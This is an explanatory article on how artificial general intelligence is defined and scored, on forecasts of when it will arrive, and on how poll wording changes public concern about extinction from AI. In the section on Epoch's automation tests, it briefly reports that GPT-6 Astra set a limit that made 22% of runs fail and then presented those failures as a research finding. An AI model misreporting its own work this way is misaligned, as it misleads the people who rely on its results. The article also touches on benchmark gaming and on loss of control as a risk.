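# Public and expert concern about AI that matches humans at every mental task

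## What "matching humans at every mental task" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at all or nearly all mental tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as playing chess or recognising faces, and cannot transfer its skill to another. Several companies, including OpenAI, say they aim to build AGI, and the prospect worries many AI researchers and much of the public. People define the term differently, and how worried they are depends partly on the definition they use.

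People have disagreed about what AGI means since the term was coined. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can replace a person in almost any kind of operation. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined the same phrase for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition in that book does not compare the system with humans. It requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including kinds that were unknown to the system when it was created.

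### What a definition has to settle

"Every mental task a human can do" could mean every task that one ordinary person can do, or every task that at least one person can do. The second standard is far higher. Hardly anyone can translate Finnish poetry, prove theorems in number theory and diagnose rare skin diseases, but there are people who can do each of these, and a machine with all such skills would have a wider range of skills than any individual. A definition therefore has to specify which people set the standard, which tasks count (everything the mind does, or only what employers pay for), and whether physical work and cost are included.

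OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" allows failure at a large minority of tasks, and "humans" could mean trainees or the best people in a profession. The definition could include physical work, which is a large part of what people are paid to do, but it leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. OpenAI has not kept to this wording. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Altman (2023), wrote of AI systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that doesn't refer to work or autonomy.

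In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a series of levels based on human performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises them. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Expert" AGI performs at the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. The chatbots of about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below "Competent".

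The word "skilled" matters because the median translator translates far better than the median adult. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a different comparison group: a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would test people and machines on the same tasks, covering ten faculties such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and plot the machine's rank among the people for each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. Hardly any person is at the 99th percentile on all ten, and a system that was would match almost everyone on each.

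Neither DeepMind scheme includes cost. A machine that did a lawyer's mental work at ten times the lawyer's fee would still count, though it would replace few lawyers. By contrast, the definition used by AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Scoring AGI ability by ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to make the idea measurable. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists assembled from a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. Ten abilities each count for a tenth of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing,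 mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. The score leaves out motor skills, touch and professional know-how.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's abilities were uneven, a pattern researchers call "jagged". It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, so it could not carry what it learned in one day's conversation into the next. Developers can partly hide this gap by feeding a model long records of earlier work each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

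An average summarizes uneven abilities poorly. The same paper acknowledges that a system could score 90% overall and still have no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*, calculated by raising each ability score to the power *p*, taking the mean, and then taking the *p*-th root. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. At *p* = ½ low scores count for more, and the same ten scores give about 49%. As *p* approaches zero, so does the overall score if any single ability scores zero. How close GPT-5 came to AGI therefore depends on how much one thinks great skill at mathematics can make up for having no lasting memory, which no test can settle.

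### AGI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, which only has to match people. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far outperforms people in nearly every field of mental work. Such an AI would surpass the best scientists and strategists by roughly as much as they surpass novices.

People often conflate AGI with superintelligence because the first might lead quickly to the second. AI research is itself a mental task, and a system that could do all of it alone, producing markedly better systems without human help, could improve its way to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a system "Recursive AI" and treat it as a separate milestone that could come before or after AGI. It could come before because a machine might be superb at AI research and still unable to follow a film. They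 also distinguish "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Someone who fears for their job and someone who fears a machine takeover may both say "AGI" while thinking of different kinds of AI.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they now score near the maximum on many of the tests that researchers built to measure them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, one of a series of abstract reasoning tests. It also said that the model had already helped to solve long-open problems. A year earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had listed the challenge behind the ARC-AGI series among the remaining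 barriers to AGI. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access, judged Astra to be one of the first models fully capable of an AI engineer's work.

Ordinary office work has been harder to automate. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models under study. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, in *How good are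 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its index of AI capabilities. The set of tasks is small and comes from one employer. It also understates progress in one respect, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one attempt.

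### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some people conclude from this record that AGI exists. The claim goes back at least to 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft wrote of "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (February 2026), answers yes. They write that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", once one makes fair comparisons and stops treating human minds as the only model (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They point to the breadth of today's systems, which do many of the clever things people do across many subjects, and argue that these systems would have satisfied Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge machines by their conversation. When Astra launched, OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared that AGI was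 here.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims that AGI is here mistake high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. Another critic argued that comparing language models with humans is unfair, because engineers designed the models to predict text and know how they operate, while nobody fully understands how human minds produce intelligence. That difference may bear on whether the models think, but judging how dangerous they are requires knowing what they can do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's note on how the *Nature* comment slides from "general intelligence" to "AGI", is more relevant to the definition. The two terms differ because a system can have some general intelligence and still have gaps too large for it to match people at nearly everything.

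*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point with the Hendrycks scores. If the standard is a well-educated adult across the full range of abilities, the systems in that 2025 study fail it, however well they do in their strong subjects. The newest models would surely do better, but Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reached a similar verdict on a current model with a looser definition. He required only that an AI be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, which he notes excludes most actual jobs. After using Fable 5.2, he called it "almost" AGI, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Current AI is therefore broad but uneven. Under this section's definition, which requires a match at nearly all mental tasks, Epoch's results are good evidence that AGI does not yet exist.

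### The worry and its vocabulary

People feared such machines before they existed. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing assumed that machines could think and asked what would follow. They would not die, and they could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so at some stage people should expect them "to take control". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

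Researchers now treat Good's proviso as a separate problem called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The outcome they fear most if alignment fails is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People could survive an existential catastrophe and even live comfortably, but they would no longer decide anything that mattered. A slump in employment or a deadly cyberattack would not qualify if humanity could recover from it.

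P(doom) is the half-joking name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Speakers differ over what they count as doom, some meaning extinction alone, and over the period they have in mind, which may be ten years, a century or all of time. They also differ in what they take for granted. A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first, usually that somebody builds AGI. An unconditional estimate includes the chance that nobody does. If one sets aside catastrophes from AI short of AGI, the two are related by simple multiplication:

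P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe, given AGI)

Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely by 2050, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Another thinks AGI is only 10% likely by then, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Both report an unconditional risk of 5%, although they disagree about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. If both became certain that AGI was about to arrive, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 10% and the second's to 50%.

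## How the definition changes forecasts and public answers

In October 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at six leading AI venues when machines would surpass people at everything. It randomly assigned each researcher one of two wordings. It asked 1,714 researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL), which exists when, for every occupation, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to judge feasibility, not adoption.

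*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) combines the answers into two forecasts, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. Neither is quite AGI, since both include physical work and require the machine to be cheaper than a person.

### The 69-year gap

The gap is hard to justify. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. If anything, FAOL should come first, because people do many tasks that aren't part of any occupation. AI Impacts found a gap of more than sixty years in its 2016 and 2022 surveys too, so an unusual batch of respondents in 2023 can't explain it.

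The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts also appears in the raw answers, so the statistical method doesn't explain it either. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of three and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the answers before this step. Some respondents were asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%, and their median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Others were given a number of years and asked for the probability. Their median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of FAOL within 50.

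Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) differ, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap, because the median estimates of the chance within 20 years were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Researchers would have to think major disruption almost certain for the assumption to account for that difference.

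The other difference, in the questions that came first, is more promising. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Having just thought about the hardest jobs to automate, they would probably give a later date. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add two possibilities that emerged from testing the questions. People may associate occupations with physical work more than they do tasks, or they may take "automation" to mean that employers have actually replaced their staff, despite being told otherwise.

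The way a question is asked can also change the forecast, even when the definition stays the same. Among researchers asked about HLMI, those who gave years for set probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier of the two headline dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He recommends pooling the two sets of answers, which puts the 50% date at 2073, though he has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement. Using a single figure stops people from picking the date they like, but if the two groups of researchers were imagining different things, 2073 is not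 a forecast of either.

### Why "every task" is a high bar

Machines meet the HLMI definition only when they can do the last remaining task, however odd or unimportant it is. Suppose there are 100 tasks and that, by some year, each has a 99% chance of being within a machine's power. If the tasks are independent, the chance that machines can do all of them is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so a person could be nearly sure of every single task and still think it more likely than not that at least one remains. For the chance of all 100 to reach 50%, each task would have to reach about 99.3%.

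Tasks are not independent, however, because one advance can bring many within reach together. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a general breakthrough that makes all 100 tasks feasible, and that without the breakthrough each task still has a 90% chance by its own route. The chance for any one task is the same as before, 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The chance for all of them is now

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^100 ≈ 0.90

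If machines will master either all the tasks or none, the probability for the whole set would be 99%. The same confidence about each task is therefore compatible with anything from 37% to 99% for the whole set, depending on how far one thinks of intelligence as a single thing that machines either have or lack. This may partly explain the 69-year gap, since the phrase "machine intelligence" suggests one breakthrough, while a list of occupations suggests a long series of separate problems.

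No amount of correlation can make the whole set more likely than its hardest member. The researchers' answers in 2023 broke this rule. They put HLMI 24 years away, but Grace and colleagues also asked about individual tasks, and the researchers put solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. The difference is small and the questions went to different random subsets. One could also object that a problem that has defeated every mathematician is not a task that human workers can do. Still, the researchers who forecast HLMI do not seem to have been picturing literally every task. (Given what AI had solved by 2026, they were also much too pessimistic about mathematics.)

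### Other definitions and their dates

Most definitions require less than matching humans at every task. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom used the name "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016). AI Impacts used the same name for a much more demanding definition, and people confuse the two. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 69-year gap but gives Müller and Bostrom's wording as the definition behind the earlier date.

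The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about AGI in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post instead describes a system that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", and does not mention cost. Under the first description, the system can fall short on up to 10% of those tasks in any one occupation, but it must reach the 90% threshold in all of them.

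Two other forecasts from 2026 use looser or narrower milestones. A February survey of 59 leaders in AI safety defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast an "Automated Coder", which exists once a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

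| Who answered | What the machine must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and theorists, 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers (FAOL) | 2116 |
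| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | More than 90% of roles, better and more cheaply than workers | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Software engineering at an AI company | Mid-2028 |

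The LEAP date is an estimate of the year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly a 40% unconditional chance of agreement by 2050, which would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. AGI may also exist for some time before most panellists agree that it does.

The spread in the table comes partly from the definitions and partly from the people surveyed. In these surveys, groups that answered the same question differed only modestly. LEAP's superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047, and its experts gave 2050. The four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed gave dates between 2040 and 2050. In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. All of these differences are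 much smaller than the gap between HLMI and FAOL, where the population was the same and only the question changed.

The safety leaders' forecast is harder to explain. Their definition takes most of its wording from FAOL, including the instruction to think of feasibility and not adoption, yet their median is 83 years earlier. They could ignore the tenth of jobs hardest to automate, so their date did not depend on the last task, and they answered more than two years later, after a period of fast progress. They are also a self-selected group, since people who expect AGI in the distant future are less likely to spend their careers on its dangers. A comparison with LEAP suggests that this selection matters. LEAP's experts answered within about three months of the safety leaders and had to consider only non-physical work, but their date was 17 years later. LEAP also set a higher standard of performance,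 which may explain part of that gap. Including physical work probably made little difference to the safety leaders' date, since one of them wrote that leaving it out would make the date only one to three years earlier.

Most of these dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected it to be slower. This is a reason to distrust the older rows of the table as predictions, but it does not affect the comparison of HLMI with FAOL, because researchers answered both questions in the same month.

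### Polls that describe the machine

Pollsters who ask the public about AGI usually have to explain what it is. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 Americans. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* (2019), the survey asked them to imagine machines able to do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". Some 31% supported developing such machines, 27% opposed it and 29% neither supported nor opposed it. Asked about the long run, 34% expected the machines to harm humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction, while a little over a quarter expected them to do good. Average support for developing these machines was about a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale than support for developing AI in general.

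GovAI's respondents also thought such machines were close. When GovAI combined their answers using AI Impacts' method, the 50% date was 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016. GovAI's definition was easier to satisfy than AI Impacts' "every task", but GovAI doubted that this could explain such a large difference. That doubt looks misplaced, given the 69 years between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. GovAI also says that a pilot study using the AI Impacts definition produced similar dates, but the wording it prints describes only a computer with the intelligence "of an average human being". The pilot therefore compared two easy definitions, and nobody has shown that the public would give an early date for machines that can do everything.

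YouGov, a commercial polling company, put its own questions to 2,082 adults in Great Britain in December 2023. Its write-up explains AGI as AI that can do "any intellectual task that a human being or an animal can perform". It found that 43% thought human-level AI would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better. Half expected it to be good for businesses, and 57% expected it to be bad for workers. YouGov also varied the intelligence of the machine:

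| AI described as | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent than the average person | 47% | 38% |
| As intelligent as a human | 37% | 50% |
| More intelligent than the average person | 26% | 60% |

Discomfort rises by 10 to 12 points with each step up. Part of this may be because people saw the three descriptions side by side, which invites ranking. The top description is also vague, because "more intelligent than the average person" fits a clever graduate as well as a superintelligence.

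In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveyed 2,000 American adults after giving them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. FLI campaigns for limits on advanced AI and chose the questions, so its answer options deserve a close look. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 57% would stop developing expert-level AI under present conditions. This includes 17% who said that nobody should ever develop it and 40% who wanted a halt until it proves safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, the combined figure was 64%. Only 5% wanted either kind as quickly as possible.

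Different answer options could account for much of the rise from the 27% who opposed such machines in GovAI's 2018 survey to FLI's 57% in 2025, though opposition may in fact have doubled. FLI's "not until it is safe" option attracts people who would welcome a safe version, and GovAI offered no such answer. Counting only the people who want expert-level AI never to exist makes opposition look lower in 2025 than in 2018, but that comparison is no better, since some of GovAI's opponents might have chosen a conditional halt. The comparison within the FLI survey is more informative, and there opposition was just seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI.

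The definition thus seems to affect the public's attitudes less than it affects the dates researchers forecast. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), offers similar evidence about researchers' attitudes. In it, 373 researchers rated the likely impact of either "high-level" or "human-level" machine intelligence, which were defined differently. The average ratings differed by 0.15 points, with a standard error of 0.10. That difference could easily be chance, though a sample of this size could also have missed a modest effect.

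One explanation is that people respond to a general picture of powerful AI and take little notice of the details. Public forecasts support this. In the FLI survey, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, or by late 2027. In 2026, LEAP asked a sample of the public when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median answer of 2037, although expert-level AI should be able to do such tasks. The two samples differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a ten-year gap.

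### Is AGI the right threshold?

AI may become dangerous before it reaches AGI, so a forecast date for AGI may be a poor guide to when to worry. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has argued that because AI's abilities are so uneven, a system can be dangerous long before it matches people at everything. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports him saying that we may already live in a world where "AI already has these dangerous capabilities". He wants scientists to test for those abilities directly. His basic point is sound. A system that cannot remember yesterday's conversation fails most definitions of AGI, but it could still help somebody break into a hospital's computers.

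The Automated Coder is a milestone of this kind, chosen for what might follow from it rather than for its likeness to a human mind. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier still.

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the arrival of AGI might change very little at first. The atomic bomb's builders could not doubt that it worked, and its effects were immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody will be able to observe the arrival of AGI in that way, because no particular level of ability has special significance. They also expect its economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity and computing did, because firms have to develop products, retrain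 staff and reorganise their work. On catastrophic risk, they distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. They argue that people can refuse to let AI act without supervision however capable it becomes, and they expect commercial incentives and regulation to push firms to keep it supervised.

They also think that a definition based on economic effects, such as OpenAI's, describes the world rather than what the AI can do. Society would not let an AI run large medical trials on people on its own authority, so no AI can fully replace a medical researcher, however capable it is. Some of the researchers who answered the FAOL question may have reasoned this way, although AI Impacts had told them to consider only feasibility.

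The argument from slow adoption is persuasive about jobs and economic growth, but weaker for harms that do not depend on wide adoption. A single criminal group can carry out a serious cyberattack, and an AI company can use its own system for AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy. On the second case, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could improve itself without limit, but they accept that they may be wrong and favour an early-warning system for it. Since they also accept that self-improving AI could come before AGI, they are closer to Bengio on the threshold than their tone suggests. They differ from people who are more alarmed over whether competing firms will really keep capable systems under tight control.

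Dropping the threshold does not settle that dispute. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also rejected the idea of "some one point where we build something completely different" in 2026 remarks that rkinas quotes, but he added that he does not doubt the power of AI.

Under a 2019 agreement, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that AGI existed. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore wrong to write, while that agreement was in force, that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, since it had a large one for Microsoft. The two companies have since moved closer to the critics' view. According to natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, they replaced the clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032.

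The complete version, in which machines can do everything, still matters because people can withhold their labour as long as some essential task needs them. Whoever controls the machines then has to bargain with them. That leverage could survive the automation of 99 tasks out of 100 and disappear with the last. Asking about "every task" therefore makes sense for someone who fears a slow and permanent loss of human influence, even though researchers have trouble predicting when machines will reach that point. If the fear is an engineered pandemic, it is much more useful to know how good the best models are at biology.

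## How the wording of a poll question changes the level of concern

How a poll asks about the danger of AI can change the public's answers much more than the kind of AI it describes. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. Later that month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults about the same fear in different words. It modelled its poll on a YouGov survey that had also found 46% concerned.

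| Question, spring 2023 | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about the possibility of AI ending the human race (YouGov) | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| Likelihood that AI causes extinction, with no time limit (YouGov) | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects (Rethink Priorities) | A fair amount or more | 28% |
| Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
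| Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | Moderately likely or more | 9% |
| Most likely cause of human extinction (Rethink Priorities) | AI | 4% |

A newspaper could have used these results to report either that nearly half of Americans feared extinction by AI or that 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all.

### What "concerned" can mean

Rethink Priorities pointed out that people may answer YouGov's question according to how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might therefore still say "very concerned".

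But this ambiguity probably did not raise the 46% by much. The YouGov survey that Rethink Priorities used as its model also asked how likely extinction was, and 17% said "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". Together they make 44%, almost as high as the figure for concern, although the question did not cover how bad extinction would be.

The time limit matters more. YouGov set none, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. Among Rethink Priorities' respondents, extending the period from 10 years to 50 raised the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely from 9% to 22%. The answer options also differed. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably choose "somewhat likely" from YouGov's list, which counts towards the headline figure, and "slightly likely" from Rethink Priorities' list, which does not.

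Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry covered AI's negative effects on people's own lives and on society, which include lost jobs as well as extinction. Whether respondents expected AI to do more harm than good was more closely related to their worry than whether they expected it to cause extinction. A person can consider extinction fairly likely but seldom think about it. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it had no figures for how much people worry about other things, so it's hard to say whether 28% is low.

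Some people may have hidden their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. People might have been slightly reluctant to admit the belief, or they might have overestimated how common it was.

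A pollster's description of AI may also affect the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Its poll offered more gradations of good and harm, which might draw people out of the middle category. But that should also have raised the share expecting harm, which was 31%, ten points lower than in Monmouth's poll. The difference must therefore have another cause as well, perhaps Monmouth's description or differences in who answered.

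### Calling opposite predictions likely

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
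| AI will help solve problems such as curing cancer | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

The first two predictions seem to conflict, yet 61% of people called one likely and 64% called the other likely. Because these figures add up to 125%, at least 25% of the sample must have called both likely, and as many as 61% could have.

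The two predictions are logically compatible, because a machine that did every intellectual task exactly as well as a person, but no better, would fulfil both. Such a machine would be unusual, since computers already calculate faster than anyone alive, but respondents may not have been thinking of calculation. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey that asked Americans to compare AI with people at different kinds of thinking. For questions requiring factual knowledge, 44% rated AI better than people and 18% rated it worse. For questions requiring creativity, 25% rated it better and 37% worse. Someone could have been thinking of factual questions when judging whether AI would do any intellectual task, and of creativity when judging whether it would surpass human intelligence. The first prediction also contains two claims, and some people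 may have responded mainly to the safer one, that AI will continue to improve.

The prediction about control is harder to reconcile with the first. Its full wording was that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore", which is hard to imagine of a machine that never surpasses human intelligence. By the same arithmetic, at least 24% called both predictions likely.

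Acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, may be part of the explanation. Hill and Roberts measured it in 2023 by giving randomly chosen groups opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions, and found that it could raise the apparent prevalence of some conspiracy beliefs by half or more. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a re-examination of their work, attributes one of the patterns they found to inattentive and fraudulent respondents on a low-quality panel. It also says that attention checks, questions designed to catch people who aren't reading, do not fully solve the problem.

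Suppose that a share *a* of people call every prediction likely, and that everyone else answers sincerely. If a pollster offered two exactly opposite predictions, the "likely" answers would add up to 100% plus *a*. Treating Yahoo/YouGov's first two predictions as exact opposites gives *a* = 25%. Removing those people from the 53% who thought AI likely to destroy humanity leaves 28 of the remaining 75 points, or

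28 ÷ 75 ≈ 37%

This illustrates the effect of wording but does not correct for it, because the two predictions are not exact opposites. A pollster could measure the effect properly by asking half the sample whether AI will destroy humanity and the other half whether AI will never destroy humanity.

Yahoo/YouGov also did not let people say they were unsure about these predictions. The previous question, on whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive, mostly negative or equally both, had a "not sure" option, and 13% chose it. Only 47% chose "mostly negative", so at least 6% of the sample thought AI likely to destroy humanity without expecting its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. "Somewhat likely" was the most common answer to all five predictions, and people who had no opinion may have chosen it.

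### Percentages and odds

Even when a poll asks for a number instead of a vague word such as "likely", the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 members of the public alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a contest for experts and superforecasters. The respondents represent the public only loosely because, as Williams, writing with the institute, notes, they were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate was 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

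The institute then asked the same group to give their answers as odds, by filling in the X in "1 in X". It also showed them the odds of some other events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20 and 2% is 1 in 50, the falls were

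any cause: 15,000,000 ÷ 20 = 750,000-fold

AI: 30,000,000 ÷ 50 = 600,000-fold

The institute had changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. But the examples clearly mattered. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed a further test in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). When the institute removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked the nearest available number. On a percentage scale, that number is often 1% or 2%.

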